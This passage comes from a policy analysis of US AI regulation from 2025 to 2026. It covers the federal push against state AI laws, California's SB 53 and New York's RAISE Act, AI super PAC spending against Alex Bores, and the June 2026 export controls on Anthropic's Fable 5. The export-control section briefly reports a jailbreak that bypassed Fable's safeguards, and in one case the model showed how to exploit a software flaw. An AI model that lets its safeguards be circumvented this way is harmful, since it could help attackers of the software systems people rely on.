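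This time the administration had an answer for Republicans like Blackburn. Shortly before the signing, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, argued that the main threat of censorship came from Democratic states and that only the federal government could stop it. The order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists three objections to state laws: they create a patchwork that is hardest on start-ups, they increasingly require companies to "embed ideological bias within models", and they sometimes regulate beyond state borders. Andreessen Horowitz had raised the first and third when it argued for a moratorium.

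The example of ideological bias was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which Trump said might "force AI models to produce false results". The law covered systems used in important decisions such as hiring and lending, and had no compute threshold or provisions on catastrophic risk. The complaint has some merit, because adjusting a model to reduce differences between groups can make its predictions less accurate. But a prediction that an applicant will do badly in a job isn't a truth the state is suppressing, and employers were already subject to discrimination law before they used AI.

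Trump told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws within 90 days. The list had to include any that made models "alter their truthful outputs", or that might compel developers to "disclose or report information in a manner that would violate the First Amendment". The second phrase allowed the free-speech argument to be used against frontier transparency laws. The leaked draft had criticised California's new disclosure law, SB 53, but the only state law named in the signed order was Colorado's. The phrase is circular as a legal test because it covers only disclosure duties that are already unconstitutional, without specifying which ones are.

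The order also created a Justice Department task force to sue states, threatened to withhold some of their broadband funding, and directed two agencies to consider federal rules that might displace state ones, but it could not repeal state laws. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) criticised major outlets for reporting that Trump had blocked the states from passing AI laws. ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) explained that the laws remained enforceable unless a court or Congress intervened.

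### What followed in 2026

The Justice Department set up the task force by a memorandum of 9 January 2026 (Werner, 2026, *U.S. Justice Department Forms AI Litigation Task Force to Challenge State Laws*). The Commerce Department's list was due by 11 March, but the department does not appear to have published it. This mattered for frontier laws in particular because Trump had told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard within 90 days of the list's publication. Without a list, that deadline never began to run.

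The first lawsuit came from Musk's AI company, xAI, which sued Colorado on 9 April, claiming among other things that the state's law compelled speech and discriminated between viewpoints, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). The Justice Department joined the case later that month. Proskauer (2026) thought this was the government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the December order. Sacks responded by posting that nobody should require models to alter truthful output for the sake of DEI, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). But the government's own complaint relied on the Equal Protection Clause rather than free speech, Barnes & Thornburg (2026) reported. In it, the government argued that the law compelled and authorised discrimination by race, sex and religion.

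Colorado then repealed the law, apparently before any court had decided whether it compelled speech. In July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed the policy statement that Trump had ordered, with the repealed Colorado act as its leading example, as Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. The FTC (2026) said the act "appears to coerce companies into altering the output of their AI models" and argued that federal law overrides such a law where the two conflict.

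The FTC also proposed to act against the companies themselves, using its power over deceptive practices to pursue developers who secretly steered outputs towards an ideological agenda instead of what users asked for or reasonably expected (Arnold & Porter, 2026). Advertising a product as neutral while deliberately slanting it may well be deceptive. But enforcing the rule would require a federal agency to judge which answers on disputed subjects were accurate.

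For this reason, civil-liberties groups argued that the proposal was itself censorship. In a joint comment, EFF, Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future said that the policy would make the FTC an arbiter of accuracy, that the agency's judgments would depend on viewpoint, and that the policy would operate as a prior restraint (EFF, 2026). They also said the statement was so vague that officials could use it to pressure AI companies informally. Andreessen had warned Weiss about this kind of government control over model outputs, but the officials in this case worked for the president he supported.

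xAI also challenged California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish information about their training data and so resembles SB 53 more closely than Colorado's law did. A federal district court refused to suspend AB 2013, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The district court's ruling does not finally decide whether the law is constitutional, but it is the closest the courts have come to testing the disclosure argument.

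xAI also challenged Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of people, and the Justice Department filed in its support, as Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reported in August. The judge refused to block the ban. He found "without hesitation" that the balance of harms heavily favoured the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. The case was about a particular harmful use of AI, the type of law that Andreessen Horowitz says states should pass, and it had no bearing on the release of frontier models.

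### Andreessen Horowitz's access to the White House

Federal policy may have moved towards Andreessen Horowitz's position because of the firm's direct access to policymakers, regardless of its public language. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026), citing current and former aides, reported that when top White House officials and senior Republican congressional staff were considering moves that could affect AI companies, they regularly called Collin McCune, the firm's chief Washington lobbyist, before anyone else outside government.

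Andreessen gave at least $4.5 million to groups supporting Trump in the 2024 election, according to The Free Press, and by December 2024 he had spent about half his time since the vote at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida home. Sriram Krishnan, who had just stepped down as a general partner at Andreessen's firm, became a senior White House adviser on AI. Scott Kupor, the firm's first employee, later became head of the federal personnel office.

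The firm's access to officials explains the December order's proposals better than the language of censorship does. The firm was asking the government in any case to displace state laws, limit regulation to uses of AI and protect start-ups from a patchwork of state rules, and it could explain these requests to officials in private. But OpenAI also wanted relief from state laws, and many Republicans were hostile to regulation before they had thought about AI. Officials called the firm first, which shows that they valued its opinion, but they may have called because they already agreed with it.

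The free-speech language probably did not depend on the firm either. Trump made his pledge about AI censorship in 2023, and the Republican platform was public before Andreessen and Horowitz announced their support for him on 16 July 2024. The campaign and the firm both drew on conservative anger at social media moderation. Andreessen's interviews may have helped to connect that anger to AI start-ups, but Trump and his advisers already believed that technology companies censored conservatives.

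Congress is a better test of whether the censorship argument persuaded people, because a president can sign an order without winning a vote. Senior Republican staff listened to the firm, but the moratorium still failed. The administration emphasized censorship more strongly in late 2025, but Congress did not pass a law overriding the states. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that again included a section on preventing censorship, and Congress had not enacted it by early December.

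## SB 53, the RAISE Act and the 2026 election campaign

While Congress argued over whether to override state AI laws, California and New York passed laws on frontier AI, SB 53 and the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) respectively. Both ended up mainly as disclosure laws, which gave opponents less to attack than SB 1047 had. The best-funded opponents then targeted Alex Bores, one of the legislators responsible, when he ran for Congress.

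### What SB 53 dropped

The Assembly amended Wiener's SB 53 into its final form on 5 September 2025, according to the California Legislature's analysis. The Senate accepted the amendments by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September (LegiScan, *CA SB53*), and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Although SB 53 was milder than SB 1047, nearly as many senators voted against it; the Senate's last vote on SB 1047 was 30 to 9.

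In *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the law firm Goodwin called SB 1047 a stricter version of SB 53. SB 53 also differs in holding large developers to precautions they write themselves instead of to a standard of care in the law.

Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer that releases a model without the outside testing promised in its published plan, even if the model has harmed nobody. If the developer follows its plan exactly and a criminal uses the model to help kill 60 people, the developer must report the incident but owes the state no penalty for the deaths. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have sued for damages in that case if the developer had not taken reasonable care. Victims can still bring ordinary negligence claims, because SB 53 leaves existing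 remedies in place.

| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Barred if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | Left to the developer | Left to the developer |
| State lawsuit over harm itself | Yes, if the developer lacked reasonable care | No | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Yearly outside audit | Required from 2026 | Not required | Not required |
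| Reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10 percent of the model's computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

The penalties are small for the companies that face them: $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's yearly revenue, since a developer must take in more than $500 million a year to count as large. A company can also protect itself by writing a vague plan, which is harder to break than a specific one. The law partly guards against this by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The argument about prison no longer applies, because no executive has to swear to anything.

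SB 53 places few requirements on start-ups. A company with less than $500 million in revenue that trains a frontier model must publish seven items when it releases the model: the company's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages the model supports, the types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on those uses. The company must also report serious incidents and comply with the law's whistleblower protections. The civil penalties apply only to large developers.

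SB 53 also avoids the question of who is responsible for a modified model, which took up much of the dispute over SB 1047. Only a person who uses, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model counts as a frontier developer. A company that downloads an open-weight frontier model and spends $20 million on fine-tuning it uses far less computation than that and has no obligations under SB 53. The original developer must publish its assessment of catastrophic risk, but the law sets no safety standard that an open release must meet.

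Fei-Fei Li, whose op-ed had been very useful to SB 1047's opponents, joined the two other leaders of Newsom's working group in a statement supporting the new law. In the California Governor's Office announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the three said the law moved California towards the principle of "trust but verify".

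### How New York's bill came to resemble California's

Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly with a master's degree in computer science, wrote the RAISE Act after concluding that Washington was unlikely to turn the AI companies' voluntary safety promises into law. He consulted people in the industry and removed some of the requirements they most disliked, including third-party audits, according to Politico's *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026). The legislature passed the bill in June 2025 by large margins.

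That version was still much closer to SB 1047 than SB 53 was. It would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It also used SB 1047's thresholds for computing power and training cost, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains.

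Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, after the legislature had agreed to amend it. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Andreessen Horowitz and others had similarly complained that SB 1047 was vague. Legislators introduced the amendments on 6 January 2026 and finished passing them on 11 March, and Hochul signed them on 27 March. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

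The amendments replaced much of the bill with California's text and removed the ban on risky releases. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which sponsors who wanted stronger rules resisted. One change particularly helps open-weight developers because it lets the original developer of a model that an unrelated party has modified describe the limits of what it knows in its incident report, according to the memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

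New York went further than California in one respect, giving its Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules and enforce the RAISE Act. Dean Ball's worry about an agency that expands its own powers fits New York's law better than SB 53, under which California's technology department can only recommend new definitions to the legislature.

### The companies' objections

The largest AI companies fought SB 53 much less than they had fought SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025. In August, OpenAI had written to Newsom to warn against duplicated and inconsistent state rules, without naming the bill. OpenAI asked California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a federal agency. After Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI welcomed it as a path towards harmony with federal policy, and Meta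 called it a positive step.

Andreessen Horowitz remained critical of SB 53. Collin McCune, its chief lobbyist in Washington, said the law included some thoughtful provisions for start-ups, but he objected that it regulated how companies develop AI, which he thought could squeeze out start-ups and entrench the biggest companies. The law requires little of start-ups, so his prediction depends on what other states do. If many passed similar laws with different definitions and deadlines, a small company would need lawyers just to find out which ones covered it.

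The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet made nearly the opposite complaint, that SB 53 covered large developers and left out others whose models might be just as dangerous. The Chamber had told Newsom much the same about SB 1047, and he had used the point in his veto message.

Opponents of the RAISE Act talked more about China and jobs. Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz called it a "stupid" state bill that would hurt the United States while its adversaries raced ahead. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, ran online advertisements in late 2025 warning that the act would stifle job growth. OpenAI supported the final New York law while asking for a federal one.

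None of these statements called the disclosure duties compelled speech, although that is the constitutional argument that best fits a disclosure law. The companies may have had little reason to make it. The legislature noted in SB 53's findings that the major developers were already publishing safety plans voluntarily, and a company that publishes such a document every year would have some trouble convincing a court that the law compelled its speech. Open source also dropped out of the argument once neither law restricted release.

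The remaining objection, that state laws formed a patchwork, had some merit in the autumn of 2025, when New York's bill still differed greatly from California's. It had much less after March 2026, when the two states used the same thresholds and similar duties, though their reporting deadlines differed and New York's regulator could still add rules. SB 53 also lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for incident reports, if one is created.

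### Leading the Future

Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future in August 2025 as a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it operates independently of candidates. Other early backers were the investor Ron Conway, the AI search company Perplexity and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data-analysis company Palantir (Moore, 2025, *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook*). The group said it had $100 million in commitments.

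Moore pointed out that the plan closely followed the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent heavily in 2024 against candidates it considered hostile. The two groups shared a strategist, Josh Vlasto, a former aide to the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo. Vlasto was Fairshake's spokesman and now ran Leading the Future with Zac Moffatt, a Republican consultant.

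*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), a Bellingcat investigation, reports that Brockman, his wife Anna, Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders eventually gave Leading the Future $125 million. Leading the Future sends most of the money it spends to two other super PACs: Think Big, which addresses Democratic voters, and American Mission, which addresses Republicans. By early November 2026, each had received $20 million.

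Meta set up its own super PACs, which were prepared to spend $65 million on the 2026 elections, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026). *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, CNN) reported that one of them, the American Technology Excellence Project, aimed in part to counter state regulation of AI. Meta was funding this effort even though it had just welcomed a state AI law in California.

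A rival network, Public First, appeared in November 2025, led by two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart. It supports AI safety rules, and Koltai found that Anthropic has given $40 million to its non-profit arm. Anthropic stipulated that the money could not go to elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis for The Intercept (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave Public First $1 million.

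KERA News' *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) quotes Leading the Future's stated mission, which is to oppose policies that "stifle innovation", help China gain "global AI superiority" or make it harder to spread AI's benefits. The group's launch announcement also stressed American leadership, economic growth and national security. A spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told reporters in 2026 that states could not balance protection and innovation "in piecemeal fashion". These statements were for journalists, donors and politicians, who follow arguments about federal and state power more closely than most voters do. Even so, neither the mission statement nor the quoted parts of the announcement mention censorship, open source or "Little Tech", the phrase used by the group's largest institutional backer.

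### Two advertisements against Bores

In October 2025, Bores entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in central Manhattan. The next month, Leading the Future named him its first target. It called the RAISE Act an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would slow American progress and help China win the race for AI leadership, Politico reported.

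Bores expected the group to avoid discussing AI with voters, because polls showed strong support for regulation. Gallup had found in September 2025 that 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if they slowed AI development. The group's first advertisement did discuss AI, but its second did not.

The first ad ran in December, while Hochul was deciding what to do with the bill. Over ominous music, Think Big told viewers that the RAISE Act would produce a "chaotic patchwork" of state laws, hurt innovation and eliminate jobs in New York without protecting the public. It then linked Bores to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good and has many members who worry about AI, and showed Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's disgraced former donor, in prison clothes. Think Big asked viewers whether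 these were the people who should shape "AI safety for our kids". Vlasto told Politico that he wanted to present Bores as an outlier from a "doomer" ecosystem.

Here Think Big presented AI safety as a good thing and complained that Bores would not deliver it. It did not repeat the argument Andreessen Horowitz had made to legislators in 2024, that a safety law was an attack on start-ups and open source. The governor was a few days from her decision, which suggests that Manhattan's voters were only part of the intended audience.

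The second advertisement, about six weeks later, accused Bores of making hundreds of thousands of dollars "building and selling the tech for ICE" at Palantir, where he had worked from 2014 to 2019. It had nothing to do with AI policy. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was responsible for the deportation raids then dominating the news. Bores replied that he had never worked on Palantir's ICE contract and had left the company over it. City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026) reported that his campaign sent Think Big a letter demanding that it withdraw the claim, and that the group refused.

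By the time City & State wrote about the ICE advertisement, Think Big had spent $326,000 on it, compared with nearly $120,000 on the one about the RAISE Act. Vlasto explained to Politico that ICE would be "a potent issue" in a Democratic primary and that his group would run whichever campaign was most effective. He did not seem troubled that Lonsdale, a backer of the wider network, had co-founded Palantir. When asked, he said Lonsdale's money had gone to American Mission, not Think Big.

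Bores adopted the underdog language that Andreessen Horowitz had used in 2024 with Little Tech. He called his opponents "AI Goliaths" and "AI oligarchs", and Public First's affiliate claimed in an advertisement that right-wing billionaires were trying to buy the seat. A group with more than $100 million from billionaires and a venture-capital firm could not easily present itself to voters as the underdog.

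### What voters heard elsewhere

Leading the Future released its first advertisement against Bores at the same time as its first in Texas, which supported Chris Gober, a Republican lawyer running for an open seat around Austin. American Mission praised him as a "Trump conservative" and referred to "promoting American technology investment" in the race against China, but did not mention AI, Gold reported. A later advertisement called him a "MAGA warrior". In Utah, Think Big recommended the Democrat Ben McAdams, saying he had "fought back against MAGA".

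Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns from groups that Leading the Future and Public First finance, and found that many did not mention AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) had earlier reported the same in the Texas primaries, where AI-linked super PACs spent over $2.8 million on at least seven candidates. A June 2026 report published by ArcaMax also found that both networks had largely avoided the subject. The unpopularity of the groups' positions cannot be the only reason, because Public First favoured regulation and so did most voters. Political consultants usually choose whatever message will move a particular electorate, and few people choose a candidate over AI.

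The network did talk about AI through Build American AI, an affiliated group that runs issue ads. The group was meant to promote federal regulation over state regulation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). It also paid social media influencers, first to praise American innovation and then to present China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans. WIRED reported in *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers* that a marketing agency was offering $5,000 for a TikTok video. An agency employee said the client wanted a push on "why beating China is so important".

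Nobody appears to have published a count of how often the network's advertisements used free speech, open source or Little Tech. Reporters quoted or described at least seven of its messages: the two main attacks on Bores, a third about Palantir employees' donations to him, two advertisements for Gober, one for McAdams and the influencer campaign. None of the quoted wording uses any of the three themes. Jobs appear in one message, China or the technology race in two, and the patchwork of state laws in one. Four are about Trump, Palantir or ICE and do not address AI policy. Journalists tend to quote the most striking lines, and a sample of seven can easily miss an occasional theme. But if open source or free speech had been a regular part of the campaign, reporters would probably have mentioned it during a year of close coverage.

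### The money for and against Bores

Published totals for the Bores race differ because they cover different groups, and several combine money from opposite sides. Sledge found that the Leading the Future and Public First networks together spent $21.3 million supporting and opposing Bores, more than two-fifths of the $50.7 million they spent in all the 2026 primaries.

Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Bores, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). If the two counts used the same filings, subtracting this from Sledge's total leaves about $13 million on Bores's side. Bores put the spending against him at over $10 million, which would leave about $11 million. By either figure, the AI networks spent more to help him than to defeat him.

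An NPR report carried by KERA News gave higher totals. Groups with links to OpenAI and Anthropic spent more than $23 million on messages for and against Bores, and all AI and technology groups together spent more than $29 million on the race. The larger total includes $3.3 million that a super PAC started by cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen spent in support of Bores. The $21 million and $29 million totals both include spending by Bores's allies, so neither is the amount spent to defeat him.

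### The June primary

Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly, on 23 June 2026. He finished second, ahead of Jack Schlossberg, President Kennedy's grandson.

Leading the Future could claim a win, but the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of its argument. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so a voter who disliked AI regulation had no reason on that ground to prefer him to Bores, though the industry had mostly left him alone. Hashim and Irwin reported that he has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The field had nearly a dozen candidates at one point, including a Kennedy and the prominent Trump critic George Conway, and Lasher had long experience as an aide to Jerry Nadler, who was giving up the seat. The most expensive early attack concerned ICE. To learn whether the "patchwork" argument had persuaded anyone, one would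 have to separate its effect from these other factors and from that of the larger sum spent on Bores's behalf.

The campaign could have worked on politicians without persuading voters. Adam Billen of Encode AI, which favours regulation, thought the purpose was to "scare other legislators into submission". Molly White, a researcher who tracks technology money in politics, told NPR that whichever side won would use the victory to threaten other candidates. Monique Priestley, a Vermont legislator who works on technology bills, told Politico that she and about 20 colleagues in other states were watching the race and were "all pretty nervous". She also said the pressure had made them more willing to help one another. If some of them have since dropped a bill out of fear, they did so because of the money, and the wording of the advertisements hardly mattered.

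### The group's troubles and the November results

Leading the Future was struggling by the autumn. It reported no new donations for the third quarter of 2026. According to Hashim and Irwin, Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI staff objected, and a spokesman for Conway said Conway regretted donating at all. They also found that the group had spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. A "kill switch" had been one of the main objections to SB 1047 in 2024.

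Hashim and Irwin, who write for Transformer, which had supported SB 1047, blamed the group's problems mostly on voters who wanted regulation. The group's spending gives this some support. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election while its network held $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes The Intercept's analysis. Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers told him that the groups had realized how unpopular AI, and especially the data centres it requires, had become.

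Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that pro-AI groups struggled to turn their money into victories. Their biggest general-election bet lost in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they had backed also lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation.

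The most quoted figures combine crypto and AI super PACs. White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that the side these groups supported had lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the morning after the election. The groups had put $74.7 million into the losing campaigns and $28.3 million into the winning ones. A week before the election, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on all its general-election races, so most of that $103 million probably came from other sources, mainly crypto. In a longer analysis, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) pointed out that the same super PACs went undefeated in races their candidates were always going to win. A high overall success rate therefore reflects their choice of races more than the effect of their advertising.

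The losses are equally poor evidence against the industry's message. Many Republicans lost in November for reasons that had nothing to do with AI, and a group that backed them in close races would have lost with almost any advertisement. Commercials that praised a candidate for supporting or resisting Trump could not have led voters to reject the case against state AI laws. A fair test would show similar voters different messages, such as one about open source and one about China, and compare their opinions afterwards.

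## Industry responses to the federal restrictions on AI models in June 2026

In June 2026, the Trump administration placed export controls on two of Anthropic's frontier models and then asked OpenAI to limit the release of one of its own. At the time, AI companies and investors were spending heavily on elections to keep states from regulating such models.

### From voluntary review to export controls

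The administration's policy began to change with Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic announced it in April and gave access only to selected companies. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, the White House opposed a plan to expand access from about 50 companies to 120. It also began discussing government review of new models before release, a Biden-era idea that Trump's officials had mocked. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department early access to their models.

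In late May, Trump abruptly postponed signing an executive order on AI after the White House had already invited AI executives, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). He said he did not want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). He signed a revised version on 2 June. In BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbyist Sean Cooksey called the revision a minor win for the industry and David Sacks because it cut the government's preview of new models from 90 days to 30. But he thought the order was otherwise much the same, and that the industry still had reason to fear a voluntary system would become mandatory.

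Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' cyber capabilities to decide which count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Trump added that nothing in that section of the order authorised a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models. The disclaimer applied only to that section and did not affect the export powers that Congress had already given the Commerce Department.

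Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards, to the public on 9 June. It released Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions, only to vetted organisations. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a "jailbreak" that bypassed some of Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent by phone. According to Fortune (2026), that call led to the first explicit US government limit on the release of a frontier model.

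On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the directive gave no details of the security concern. The company also said it had seen the jailbreak used to find a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

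More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The jailbreak may have been slightly more serious than Anthropic's statement implied, since Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reported that in one case the model also showed how to exploit a flaw. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

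The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Steptoe reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for security flaws in its own models, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the result a fragile truce.

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had asked it to limit the launch. The administration cleared a general release on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it.

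### The legal power, compared with SB 1047

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restricted the Anthropic models with an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department can send such a letter privately, without first writing a general rule. Charlie Bullock, who read the letter, said it treated access to Fable as requiring individual licences under the Export Control Reform Act (Bullock (2026), in *BIS’s legal theory for ordering Anthropic to shut down Fable access*). The restriction also applied inside the United States, because giving controlled technology to a foreign national there counts as sending it abroad, known as a "deemed export".

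The Biden administration had already issued a rule in January 2025 requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed AI models, but the rule exempted open weights and did not cover ordinary use of a model over the internet. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI policy in that administration, told Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, that the administration had generally kept deemed exports out of its controls on emerging technology to avoid disrupting American businesses. He added that Trump's officials were not enforcing the Biden rule when they imposed their own, much broader restriction.

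| | SB 1047, final text | Letter of 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could stop a model | A court, if the attorney general sued | The Commerce Department |
| Test | Unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm | No public test |
| Who would lose access | Everyone, after a shutdown order | Foreign nationals, and in practice everyone |
| Time for the company to respond | A court case | Hours |
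| Other duties | Safety protocol, audits, incident reports, shutdown capability | None |

SB 1047 would have required far more of developers, because its safety duties applied whether or not anything had gone wrong. The letter required no testing or paperwork from anyone who did not want to export the two models. But SB 1047 gave developers a standard to meet. A jailbreak that revealed a few known software flaws would have fallen far short of the bill's threshold for critical harm, unless it showed that the model could enable something much worse.

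The letter also received less outside scrutiny. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision and that the law required no such review. The Export Control Reform Act exempts such decisions from the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies in court, although a company can still bring a constitutional claim. Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June asking for his legal authority, technical evidence and criteria, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026).

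These features make the controls a good test of the language used against earlier bills. Biden's order required reports and SB 53 required disclosures, but neither made anyone ask for permission. Lutnick's announcement on 30 June that "a license is no longer required", quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, confirms that one had been required for 18 days. A discretionary export licence, with no published standard and little access to the courts, closely resembles the scheme that Daniel Bernstein fought in the 1990s.

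The comparison with prior restraint is imperfect because Bernstein wanted to publish code that other programmers could read, while Anthropic was selling access to a service and had no plans to publish its weights. A speech claim would therefore depend mostly on the unsettled argument from users' rights. When asked whether the executive branch had the power to impose the restrictions, Dean Ball answered "yeah probably". He thought the case might raise "interesting speech territory" but probably would not.

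The GPT-5.6 request was closer to prior restraint in its timing, because it came before the public release. It was also harder to challenge because OpenAI had formally agreed to it, though perhaps not freely. Two weeks earlier, the government had shown what it could do to a company that resisted, and HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) described the voluntary framework as backed by the threat of immediate export controls.

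### The free-speech objection

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) applied its argument from the encryption cases to the controls. It held that freedom of expression requires access to the tools people use to communicate, so restricting AI models raises the same concerns as restricting encryption software did. EFF called export controls "uniquely susceptible to abuse", especially when officials impose them alone and without clear standards. It also thought the controls made people less safe, because security teams lost a tool for finding flaws before attackers did.

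EFF's point about standards is its best one, and a court could accept it without deciding that model weights are speech in general. The judges in Bernstein's case objected mainly to how much discretion officials had. EFF's broader argument, based on access, is weaker because it would apply to any restriction on a useful communication tool. That includes some restrictions EFF might accept, since it conceded that the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI may justify limited rules.

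EFF also suspected retaliation. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or spying on Americans, and a court had temporarily blocked the sanctions. Some circumstantial evidence supports the suspicion. Lawfare noted that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the move against Anthropic. But the government later restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 too, and OpenAI was not feuding with the Pentagon. Hostility may explain why officials treated Anthropic so abruptly, but not why they wanted control over new models.

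Other critics worried that a licensing power could affect what AI models say. In May, before the order, the James Madison Institute had warned that coercive reviews could lead officials to ask a developer why its model disagreed with federal policy. The warning echoed Andreessen's 2023 fear of political control over AI, this time about a Republican administration. No evidence has emerged that the government asked Anthropic or OpenAI to change their models' political answers.

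### What companies and investors said

Anthropic objected to the controls without using the language of civil liberties. It said that if every developer had to withdraw a model because of one narrow jailbreak, new releases across the industry would essentially stop. It also repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". That position is consistent with its cautious approval of the amended SB 1047.

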